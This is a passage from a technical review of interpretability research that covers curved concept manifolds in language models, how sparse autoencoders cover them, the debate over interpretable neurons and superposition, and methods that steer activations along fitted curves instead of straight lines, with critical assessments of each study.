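The largest GPT-2 model has about four times as many parameters as Pythia 410M but predicted only 20% of the breaks, which suggests that the training text matters more than size. Probe scores are a poor guide to how well a model predicts breaks. The probe reads the count slightly better in Pythia 160M than in Pythia 410M, although the smaller model predicts far fewer breaks. The probe does badly on Gemma 3 4B, even though Gemma 3 models are good at predicting breaks.

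The average activations again lie in order along a helix-like curve, except in GPT-2, where the pattern is much less clear. T-Tech also found features that each respond to a limited range of counts, and together their peaks span almost the whole line. Automatically generated descriptions of these features often missed their connection to position.

Open models differ from Haiku in two ways. Their best probe for the character count was never in the first two layers, where Haiku's count is already easy to read. In all of them except GPT-2, three directions capture at least 94% of the variance in the curve, while Haiku's curve takes six to reach 95%. The open models' curves may have fewer ripples, which would be consistent with less precise counting. In the strongest models, the curve makes one turn in about 155 characters, close to the line width. But T-Tech tested only one width, so the match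 could come from the range of counts plotted rather than from anything the models learned about width.

T-Tech ran no interventions, but Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) did in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. They found a similar helix in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the three directions that contain it made the model's line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random directions had little effect. Even before the removal, Llama was not very precise, and at widths of up to 300 characters its breaks missed the right place by 13.5 characters on average.

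These two studies looked for the count and did not look for the twisting. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) describes the closest match to Haiku's boundary heads. In that study, Llama 3.1 70B was asked to write sentences of a given length that end in a given word, such as a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope". Three attention heads in layer 18 read the target length from the prompt. One responds most strongly early in the sentence, one towards the middle and one just before the end, so together they count down.

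The same heads respond when the model has to infer the length. In one test, the prompt contained two random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, followed by a third. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with activations from a prompt with strings of 10 to 24 characters. Llama then usually predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length.

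In these heads, the keys for different target lengths lie on one curve and the queries for different positions lie on another. In two of the three heads, the curves line up so that the query for a position is most similar to the key for the target length equal to it. The similarities also show ringing. This is good evidence that the mechanism isn't unique to Haiku, although two of the three researchers also worked on the Haiku study.

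Dunefsky and colleagues then searched ordinary text for places where the heads' output signalled that an end was near, and found DNA sequences, table cells, haikus and tweets quoted in news articles. They picked these examples by hand and did not intervene on them, so the examples show where the heads are active but not how much the heads matter there.

### Brackets, indentation and tables

The same geometry might appear in other tasks that involve ordered quantities. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for it in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B. They studied the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation level of Python code, the row and column of a table cell, and the order of magnitude of a number.

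The twist score measures how much a head's query matrix changes the relative distances between the average activations for different values. It is 1 minus the correlation between the pairwise distances before and after the matrix is applied, so 0 means that the head keeps the arrangement as it was.

| Quantity | Best probe, on new examples | PCA directions for 90% of variance | Highest twist, Gemma 2 | Highest twist, Qwen3 4B |
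|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 53–57% correct | 1 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Table column | 98–100% correct | 1 | – | – |
| Indentation | 94–95% correct | 1–3 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Table row | 75–82% correct | 1–4 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Magnitude | R² of 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 | 0.29 | 0.72 |

Indentation in Qwen3 4B comes closest to the Haiku result, since several heads rearrange the values strongly while keeping them in order. For magnitude, Qwen's heads also have high twist scores, but they scramble the order. None of the three models arranges magnitudes along a clear curve.

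High twist scores may also come from the enormous activations that many models produce at the start of a text. These activations would distort the twist score, and they could explain why the share of variance along the first direction for indentation jumps suddenly to almost 100% in Qwen's middle layers.

Bassi and Tomar treat bracket depth and table column as successful replications because one direction captures over 90% of the variance. But a curve that lies almost entirely along one direction is nearly straight, whereas Haiku's curve bends through six directions. In Gemma 2 2B, the averages for bracket depths 2 to 10 are almost identical and only depth 0 stands apart, which looks more like a signal for being inside or outside brackets than a count. The bracket probe was also over 99% accurate on its training examples but far less accurate on new ones.

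They suggest that models form clean one-dimensional curves when the quantity can be determined from the token alone, and more complicated shapes when it depends on earlier text. They believe bracket depth can be determined from the token alone, which is hard to accept because the same opening bracket can occur at any depth.

Bassi and Tomar also replaced the part of an activation along the three leading directions with the corresponding part from a token with a different value. For indentation, this lowered the probe's accuracy by 49 to 67 percentage points, while replacing random directions made almost no difference. They say in their ICML abstract that this "causally confirms" the role of these subspaces. However, they chose the directions because they separate the values, so replacing them was almost certain to lower the accuracy of a probe for those values. They did not test whether the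 models' own output changes, such as how a model indents the next line of code.

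## A rhyme curve, sparse autoencoders and the return to neurons

Researchers chose character counts and bracket depths in advance and then looked for them. Goodfire's researchers found a curve in Llama 3.1 8B that few people would have thought to look for, along which lie words that rhyme or nearly rhyme with "-ore". The SAE features that reconstruct this curve have labels such as "words beginning with Hor". Another language model usually writes such labels after reading the texts where a feature is most active. A label may be accurate for those texts, but nobody reading the labels one by one would guess that the curve is about rhyme.

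### Three ways to cover a circle

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues describe three ways an SAE can cover a curved manifold: shattering, compact capture and dilution. To see how they differ, suppose the twelve hours of a clock face lie on a circle in activation space.

An SAE that shatters the circle has a separate feature for each hour. At three o'clock, only the three o'clock feature is active. The twelve labels would be easy to write, but they wouldn't show that twelve is next to one.

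In compact capture, a small, fixed group of features serves as axes for the whole circle. If strengths could be negative, two features would be enough, one pointing right and one pointing up. Most SAEs allow only positive strengths, but three features can work if they point towards 12, 4 and 8 o'clock. Suppose each feature's strength is 1 plus the cosine of the angle between its direction and the hour. At 3 o'clock the strengths are 1, 1.87 and 0.13, and the three directions, scaled by these amounts, add up to an arrow that points exactly at 3. Each feature is active at eleven of the twelve hours, so the texts that activate it would look like a jumble of times.

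Dilution lies in between. Eight features might each cover a stretch of four or five hours, with different widths and plenty of overlap. Three o'clock would activate about three of them, and four o'clock would activate some of the same features and perhaps another.

Bhalla and colleagues define capture precisely. An SAE captures a manifold to within ε if there is a small group S of features such that, for every point x on the manifold,

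‖x − Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ‖ ≤ ε

where the sum runs over the features in S, dᵢ is a feature's direction and fᵢ(x) is its strength at x. The group has to be the same at every point. They proved that an idealised SAE with a low enough reconstruction error can do this for a manifold that spans k dimensions, provided that k of its features span those same dimensions and that the cosine similarity between any two features stays below 1/(2k − 1). For a flat circle the limit is 1/3. For a curve that bends through six dimensions, as the character count does in Claude 3.5 Haiku, it is 1/11, a much stricter condition.

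### What trained autoencoders do

To see when each pattern occurs, the researchers first made synthetic data with a known structure. They took eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, Möbius strips and helices, and made six versions of each. They placed these at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space and added a few together to produce each data point. They then trained SAEs with 512 features and varied how many could be active at once. Capture worked best with about four active features. The SAEs shattered the shapes when fewer were allowed, and redundant features also became active when more were allowed, which is dilution.

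Nobody knows the right setting for a real model. The researchers trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 64 to 256 active features per token, and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each known concept, such as years or temperatures, they picked the feature that best reconstructed the manifold, then repeatedly added the one that explained the most of what was left. The reconstruction kept improving well after there were more features than dimensions spanned by the manifold, so the SAEs were diluting it. Some of the features for years follow the decade, while others follow the last digit and become active every ten years.

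Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives the labels of two features at opposite ends of the temperature curve, "Cold weather and its effects" and "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments". Both are accurate, but a researcher who saw only one would not learn that Llama represents temperatures in order. A label is therefore best read as describing a region, and neighbouring labels may matter as much.

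Dilution could also explain two common complaints about SAEs. Training the same SAE twice often gives different features, which is less worrying if there are many equally good ways to divide a curve into features. Changing a single feature also often steers a model badly, perhaps because moving the activation in one direction takes it off the curve.

It also makes counting a model's concepts harder. In the clock example, one circle can produce three, eight or twelve features, depending on how the SAE covers it. An SAE with a million features therefore doesn't show that the model has a million concepts. The true number could be much lower if many features are pieces of curves, but some features also respond to several concepts, which would raise it.

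### Grouping features by when they are active

If the features that represent a curve are scattered among thousands of others, researchers need a way to identify which ones belong together. Engels and colleagues, who found the weekday circle, grouped features whose directions had high cosine similarity. This method can miss features of the same curve, because those that serve as axes may be at right angles and those on opposite sides of a circle may point in opposite directions.

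Bhalla and colleagues looked instead at *when* features are active. They used the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let sᵢ be +1 when feature i is active and −1 when it isn't. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Here hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active, and Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly features i and j tend to be active together after accounting for the other features. A large negative Jᵢⱼ is as useful as a large positive one. If an SAE splits the week into a separate feature for each day, its Monday and Tuesday features almost never occur together, which is a sign that they belong to the same concept. Simple correlation is less reliable, partly because a feature that is active almost everywhere co-occurs with everything.

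The researchers compared five measures on nine features, three each for weekdays, colours and temperature. The Ising values sorted the features into the right groups, while cosine similarity and correlation did not. However, the test was small, and a simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is, did about as well as the Ising model. Cosine similarity can still be useful, since it worked for the weekday circle.

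The full pipeline clusters all of an SAE's features by their Ising values, then projects activations onto the space that each cluster spans. In Llama 3.1 8B, it recovered temperature, colours and political bias without labels. It also found a previously undescribed manifold for how imprecise or uncertain a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues call the method "a workaround, not a solution". Its results depend on the SAE, and features that respond to several concepts make the clusters less distinct.

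### Learning blocks instead of directions

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, changed what the second network learns. Their block-sparse featurizers divide the directions into small blocks and rebuild an activation from a few whole blocks:

ĥ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + z₃D₃ + …

Each D is a block of, say, three directions, and each z is a list of three coordinates, which may be negative. For most blocks all the coordinates are zero. Whether a block is active indicates whether the concept is present, and the coordinates give the concept's value.

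The researchers derived this design from probability theory. If each concept is either absent or present at an unknown position within its block, the most probable reconstruction is the one that minimises

½‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

An SAE that penalises every active direction gives a point with three coordinates three times the penalty of a point with one, which discourages it from using a fixed set of axes. Here, once a block is active, using more of its coordinates adds no penalty. Finding the exact minimum would take too long, so the simplest version keeps only the blocks with the longest coordinate vectors. A block with coordinates (3, −4, 0) has length 5 and ranks above one with (4, 1, 0), whose length is about 4.1. Since rotating the axes within a block leaves its length unchanged, the individual directions have no meaning of their own and don't need labels.

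On artificial sums of manifolds, the best-matching block explained 93 to 97% of the variance of each shape. An ordinary SAE explained about 53%, and the best possible score was 99%. These data were generated exactly as the method assumes, so a good result was to be expected. On DINOv3, an image model from Meta, blocks described the activations more compactly than SAE features did, and most concepts took two to four dimensions. For example, an SAE had one feature for a rabbit's face, while the block for faces placed the nose and the eyes at different positions.

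A block gives only the flat space that contains a manifold, so a researcher still has to find the curve inside it. A curve like Haiku's character count would also need a larger block than most of these concepts did. The experiments cover image models, so it is not yet known how well blocks recover something like the rhyme curve.

Fel and colleagues also returned to InceptionV1, a 2014 image model with well-known "curve detectors", neurons that respond to curved lines. They found that all of these neurons read from a single continuous, curved manifold. Each neuron is easy to understand alone, and together they cover the manifold. This finding is relevant to a dispute that began in October 2026 about whether researchers need SAEs at all.

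### The case for single neurons

Early interpretability researchers tried to read neurons, the entries in an MLP's expanded vector, one at a time. Many gave up because neurons often seemed polysemantic, each responding to several unrelated things. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition was a proposed explanation, in which a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts together. Researchers turned to SAEs to separate those concepts.

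*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that the circuits leading to a model's answer are as sparse when traced through MLP neurons as through SAE features. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went much further, arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons.

Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the same size and training data, and found 99 to 100% of them easy to interpret. The same was true of versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. On the superposition account, the smaller versions should have packed unrelated concepts together. Instead they had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had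 several for particular kinds of car. This is the most persuasive part of the essay because it varies how much room a network has, which superposition is supposed to depend on.

Cammarata also retracts the example that introduced superposition, a circuit Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to be spread across unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could read it. But according to Cammarata, no later neuron reads that combination.

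The evidence from language models is more preliminary. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts the two signs, or "poles", separately. In Qwen3-32B, an estimated 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In a 2023 Anthropic study, the median neuron of a small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata warns that the Qwen3-32B percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then grew during training to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this spread to related text "recursive generalization", though a stricter judge might count it as two jobs.

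Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea more formally on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They then sorted each neuron's strong activations into roles, based on which earlier neurons cause them and which later neurons use them. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role, although some were polysemantic.

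AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The predictions were right 95% of the time, but the comparison passages were random text, which is easy to tell apart from, say, passages about Colorado. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

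### What a neuron adds

Both studies describe neurons partly by what makes them fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) focused on what neurons contribute. When a neuron fires, it adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. In an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron in layer 28 fires in a prompt about a password-cracking program and in another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author, although it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. The automatic description of when it fires doesn't mention John.

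Shone and Dunlap read these vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates how a small change at one layer affects the model's later output, averaged over many positions in text. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

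The 1% figure depends on the accuracy of the lens. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some text positions add a lot of noise to the J-lens average. The lens also gives its readings as tokens, so it may miss a contribution that doesn't correspond to any word, such as a small shift along a curve.

Neurons seem useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from decomposing whole models and towards work that can help safety within about 18 months, so practical results like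 these may now matter more to Anthropic.

### How many neurons a token needs

The sparsity result of Tigges and colleagues comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, finding how many neurons each must keep per token for its prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9%.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
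|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons (37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 21.5% in the largest), but the number needed still rises because they have so many more. Even if every neuron had a perfect description, a complete account of how the largest Gemma 3 model processes one token would involve hundreds of thousands of neurons.

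inneratom-ai also points out that Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched, the shared one that processes every token. Counting it, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together brings this down to 12%, so the model is still sparse, just less than the headline figure suggests. None of this tests whether the neurons are readable, and inneratom-ai plans a separate study of Cammarata's 90%.

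### Neurons and curves

Readable neurons remove one reason to believe in superposition, but neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways this can happen. In the simplest, two neurons represent one concept along (1, 1) and another along (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but the directions are at right angles and there are as many dimensions as concepts.

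A model could also have readable neurons and still use superposition elsewhere. Each of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers has about 14,000 neurons, so more than 450,000 output vectors share a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, too many for all of them to be at right angles. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because the residual stream needs compression much more and because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but it fits the evidence so far better than the view that superposition is everywhere or the view that it is nowhere.

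Claims about concept manifolds are also mostly about the residual stream, so they don't have to conflict with the existence of readable neurons. For example, Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in Llama's addition whose individual outputs combine into positions on circles.

Researchers still disagree about which unit to study. Tigges and colleagues argue that single neurons are meaningful units, whereas Bhalla and colleagues think interpretability should be built around whole geometric objects. In Cammarata's audit, a neuron that responds to one stretch of a curve would count as having one main job, but its description, like "words beginning with Hor", could be accurate and still reveal nothing about the curve. High scores for individual descriptions therefore can't settle the disagreement. Neurons do have a clear advantage over SAE features because they belong to the model itself. Their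 number and boundaries don't change when a researcher trains a larger SAE or lets more features be active at once.

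## Steering along a curve instead of a straight line

Steering changes a model's behaviour by changing its activations while it runs. It leaves the weights unchanged and usually needs fewer examples than fine-tuning, so it could be an easier way to make a model more cautious or less likely to flatter users. Most steering methods move activations in a straight line. If the values of a concept lie along a curve, a straight path between two of them leaves the curve, and the model may behave oddly at the points in between.

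### Why straight-line steering is unreliable

The standard method, linear steering, starts with pairs of texts that differ in one behaviour, such as an answer that flatters the user and one that doesn't. The researcher subtracts the average activation of the second group from that of the first, which gives a steering vector v, and adds a multiple of it to new activations:

h → h + αv

The number α sets the steering strength. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reviews the method's problems. Steering works on average for many behaviours, but it has no effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others. Large values of α also make the text worse.

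Braun steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-option questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, and found two properties of the training activations that predict success. The first is directional agreement. Each pair of texts has its own difference in activations, and steering is more reliable when these differences point in roughly the same direction as v. The average of two equally long differences at right angles is 45 degrees from each. With 100 such differences, all at right angles to one another, the average is 84 degrees from each and represents none of them well. The second property is separability, which is how far apart the two groups lie along v compared with the spread within each group.

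Researchers can calculate both before steering, so both can serve as useful warnings. Rewording the training prompts seems to help less, since seven prompt styles gave vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well.

Braun concludes that a straight line is often too simple to approximate how the model represents a behaviour. This is plausible, but the differences could also scatter because the training texts are noisy. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, offer an explanation that doesn't involve curves. They keep the assumption that every concept is a direction but drop the assumption that the directions of unrelated concepts are at right angles, which can't hold when a model has more concepts than dimensions.

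For any one prompt, the ideal direction runs from its activation to the activation for the same prompt with an added instruction to express the concept. This direction is the axis of an imaginary cylinder. A steering vector comes from many prompts, so it also pushes the activation sideways. The hypothesis is that some sideways pushes help the concept appear, while others strengthen competing concepts.

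Gao and colleagues proved that we can't tell from the axis alone which sideways pushes will help. Suppose three concepts lie along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A difference of (1, 1) could mean that the third concept changed or that the first two both did. The same sideways push could have different effects in these two cases, even though the axis is the same.

Gao and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 100 concepts. In Gemma 2B, removing the sideways part of the steering vector kept the text coherent at higher steering strengths, but the concept also needed stronger steering to appear. Prompts with similar axes didn't respond to steering in similar ways (the correlation was −0.03). This fits the hypothesis, but noisy responses could also explain it. They don't propose a better way to steer, and finding a prompt's axis requires an example of the desired result.

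### Fitting one curve to activations and another to outputs

Following a curve requires knowing where it is. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", along with similar questions about months, letters and ages. They recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32 and fitted a curve in three steps:

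1. They used PCA to reduce each activation from 4,096 numbers to 64.
2. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer, which gave one point, or centroid, for each day.
3. They drew a cubic spline through the centroids. This is a smooth curve made of pieces that each follow a cubic formula. For weekdays and months, the spline closes into a loop.

They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For a weekday question, the output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens. When Llama answers "Friday", it also gives some probability to Thursday and Saturday, so the averages for the seven days form a loop here too. The distance between two lists p and q is the Hellinger distance:

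d(p, q) = √(Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²) / √2

The distance between two lists of probabilities is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they share no possible answers. Because the probabilities in a list add up to 1, their square roots are the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1. The researchers kept the second curve on that sphere.

### From Monday to Friday

Let h₀ and h₁ be the centroids for Monday and Friday, and let t run from 0 to 1. The two paths are

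straight: (1 − t)h₀ + t·h₁
curved: s((1 − t)u₀ + t·u₁)

where u₀ and u₁ are the positions of Monday and Friday along the curve, and s turns a position into an activation. If Monday is at position 0 and Friday at position 4, the curved path is at s(2), or Wednesday, when it is halfway. (Going backwards through the weekend would be one day shorter, but this example goes forwards.)

To see what goes wrong on the straight path, suppose the days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and later layers score each day by w·h, where w is that day's point on the circle.

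| Position | Monday | Wednesday | Friday | Saturday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Halfway, straight | 0.05 | −0.22 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Halfway, curved | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| End | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | 0.62 |

Wednesday's score stays at −0.22 along the entire straight path, so "Wednesday" is never the highest-scoring day. Halfway along, every day has a low score, and the model can output a token unrelated to days of the week. Of the days, Saturday and Sunday score highest there because the straight line passes on their side of the centre.

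Llama behaves similarly. In a demonstration from Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, steering along the curved path moves probability from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday and Friday in turn. Midway along the straight path, the most likely tokens aren't days of the week. Wurgaft and colleagues compared 50 points along each path, averaged over 16 prompts, and found that probability on the straight path jumped between values that aren't neighbours, which they call "teleportation".

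### How closely the two curves match

Wurgaft and colleagues first checked whether answers that are far apart on the activation curve are also far apart on the output curve. They then measured how natural the steered outputs were. At each point of a path, they took the distance from the steered output p to the nearest point q on the output curve,

−log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ)

and added up these distances to get the path's energy. A low energy means that the outputs resemble those the model gives without steering.

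| Answers | Correlation with output distance, along the curve | Correlation with output distance, straight line | Energy, curved path | Energy, straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the curved path's energy was 2.8 times lower.

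The correlations are less impressive than they look, because both curves pass through the same answers in the same order. If each extra year of age adds a roughly constant length to each curve, both distances are roughly proportional to the number of years between answers, so they will correlate almost perfectly whatever the shapes of the curves.

The energies are better evidence, but the comparison was unequal. The curved path replaced only the 64 PCA components of an activation and left the rest unchanged. The straight path replaced all 4,096 numbers, which also erased whatever else the activation contained about the prompt and may have caused some of the damage.

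*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) confined both paths to the 64 components in an instruction-tuned version of the model, and the curve's energy advantage almost vanished. For weekdays, the energies were 0.1011 for the curve and 0.1014 for the straight line, on a different scale from the table's. But neither path steered well. The target day was the top prediction at the end of only 29% of the weekday paths, and about 95% of the top predictions along the way weren't weekdays.

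Months and ages are a fairer test because both paths always ended with the target as the top prediction. In these tests, the straight line had slightly lower energy, but the curve passed through more of the values in between. The finding that the curve moves through the values in order therefore seems more robust than the 2.8-fold difference in energy.

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose 20 points on the output curve between two answers and used an optimiser to search for activations that would produce those outputs. The search started from the straight line and didn't use the fitted activation curve, although it was limited to the first 32 PCA directions. If the activation curve matters for behaviour, the search should bend the path towards it, and it did. For weekdays, months and letters, the R² between the resulting path and the activation curve was 0.75 to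 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for the straight line. For ages, it was only 0.47, compared with 0.24 for the straight line. Either the search stopped too early, or activations away from the age curve can produce similar outputs.

The layer also matters. By layer 28 the model has already computed the answer, so a close match between activations and outputs is less surprising than it would be in the middle of the network. Gupta and colleagues moved activations around the weekday circle in an early layer and saw the output change in steps.

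The same approach works on surfaces. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated words, such as "film" and "rain", to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a random walk of 2,048 words across it. The model learned from the walk which words were neighbours. Steering along one coordinate of a fitted surface moved the predicted position up or down the grid and barely changed its horizontal position, while steering along a straight path again made the predicted position jump. The grid existed only in the prompt, so word statistics from training can't explain this surface, although they can explain the weekday circle. The researchers had to supply each word's grid position to fit the surface.

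### Changing one belief without disturbing another

Straight-line steering can also change something it was meant to leave alone. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number roughly follow the same distribution. The researchers describe this as a belief about the distribution's mean and standard deviation.

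In one experiment, the mean of a distribution varied from 300 to 700 while its standard deviation stayed at 100, and the model's activations lay along a curve. To move the model's belief about the mean from 300 to 500, linear steering added half the difference between the activation centroids for 300 and 700. This raised the predicted mean to 500 but also made the predictions much more spread out. Steering along a spline through the centroids changed the mean and largely preserved the spread.

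Linear probes, each trained to recognise one value of the mean, gave a similar result. Steering along the difference between the probes for 300 and 700 widened the spread of the predictions. Gradually changing the steering direction by blending the probes for the values in between kept the spread steady, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

A wider spread isn't always unnatural, though. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the numbers in a list from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predictions became more spread out and took about 300 more numbers to narrow again. An unsteered model can therefore also leave the curve as its predictions shift from one distribution to another. The curve suits a researcher who wants to change only the mean, so the researcher has to decide what to hold constant before fitting it.

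Controlling two quantities at once takes more data. Sarfati and colleagues couldn't reconstruct the surface for all combinations of mean and standard deviation by adding the two separate curves together.

### Finding a path without labels

Fitting a spline requires the correct answer to every training question and the order of the answers. Oozeer and colleagues' method needs only a list of possible answers, such as the seven weekday tokens. They trained a small encoder network to compress activations so that the distance between two compressed activations matches the Hellinger distance between the model's outputs. An optimiser then searches for the path along which the compressed activation travels the shortest distance. The method is named after Riemannian geometry, in which the length of a small step can depend on its location. Here, steps that change the output more count as longer.

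| Answers | Energy, better of straight line and spline | Energy, label-free path | Target's final probability, straight line or spline | Target's final probability, label-free path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.009 | 5% | 20% |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.046 | 13% | 47% |
| Letters | 0.023 | 0.035 | 6% | 7% |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.531 | 14% | 79% |

The label-free path gave the target a higher probability in all four tasks, but its outputs were less natural for letters and ages. For ages, it passed through only 14% of the intermediate values, compared with 95% for the spline.

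It is also unclear whether the gains come from the path's shape. The label-free method replaced all 4,096 numbers in each activation, while the straight line and the spline changed only 64 components. When Oozeer and colleagues restricted their encoders to the same 64 components, the method had no effect. They didn't test the obvious control, a straight line through the full space. The optimiser starts from that line, so the paths it found may have stayed close to it.

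### Traits with no natural order

Weekdays and ages have known values in a known order, and the answer is usually a single token, but neither is true of traits such as honesty. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested curved steering on such traits, using only examples with and without the trait.

Curveball steering uses kernel PCA, which in effect adds products of coordinates, such as squares, before finding the main directions. For example, the circle x² + y² = 1 becomes a straight line when plotted with x² and y² as the coordinates. The method moves the activation in a straight line in the new coordinates and converts the result back, which produces a curved path through activation space. It then restores the part of the activation that the conversion loses. The direction and size of the push therefore depend on where the activation starts, whereas linear steering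 pushes every activation the same way.

The table gives the increase each method produced in two small models. The first four rows show the increase in the probability of choosing the matching answer to a two-option question, in percentage points. The last four show the increase in a judge model's score for free text, which is out of 100.

| Trait | Llama 3.2 1B, Curveball | Llama 3.2 1B, linear | Phi 3.5 mini, Curveball | Phi 3.5 mini, linear |
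|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball steering did better than linear steering in seven of the eight comparisons on two-option questions. In free text, which is closer to how people use an assistant, linear steering did better in four comparisons and Curveball in three, with one tie.

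Raval and colleagues attribute the gains to curvature. In artificial data on spheres, their method's advantage grew as the spheres became more curved. For real activations, they trained autoencoders, which compress activations and rebuild them, and compared geodesic distances with straight-line distances. The ratios often differed from 1, which they take as evidence that the activations are curved. But they measured the straight-line distances in the compressed space, whose scale is arbitrary. If an autoencoder halves every distance, the ratio is 2 even for flat data.

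None of these studies tested honesty. Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and persuasion as untested. Fitting a spline for honesty would require texts graded from frank to deceptive, and their representations might not lie along a single curve. Whole answers are also harder to compare than probabilities for the seven days of the week. An encoder like the one Oozeer and colleagues trained would need a way to measure how far an honest answer is from an evasive one.

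No developer appears to steer a released system along a fitted curve. Curveball steering would add computation for every token, and Raval and colleagues tested it only on models with up to about 4 billion parameters. Work closer to deployment still uses straight directions, for example to limit how far a model drifts from its usual persona.

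## Training a model towards a chosen shape

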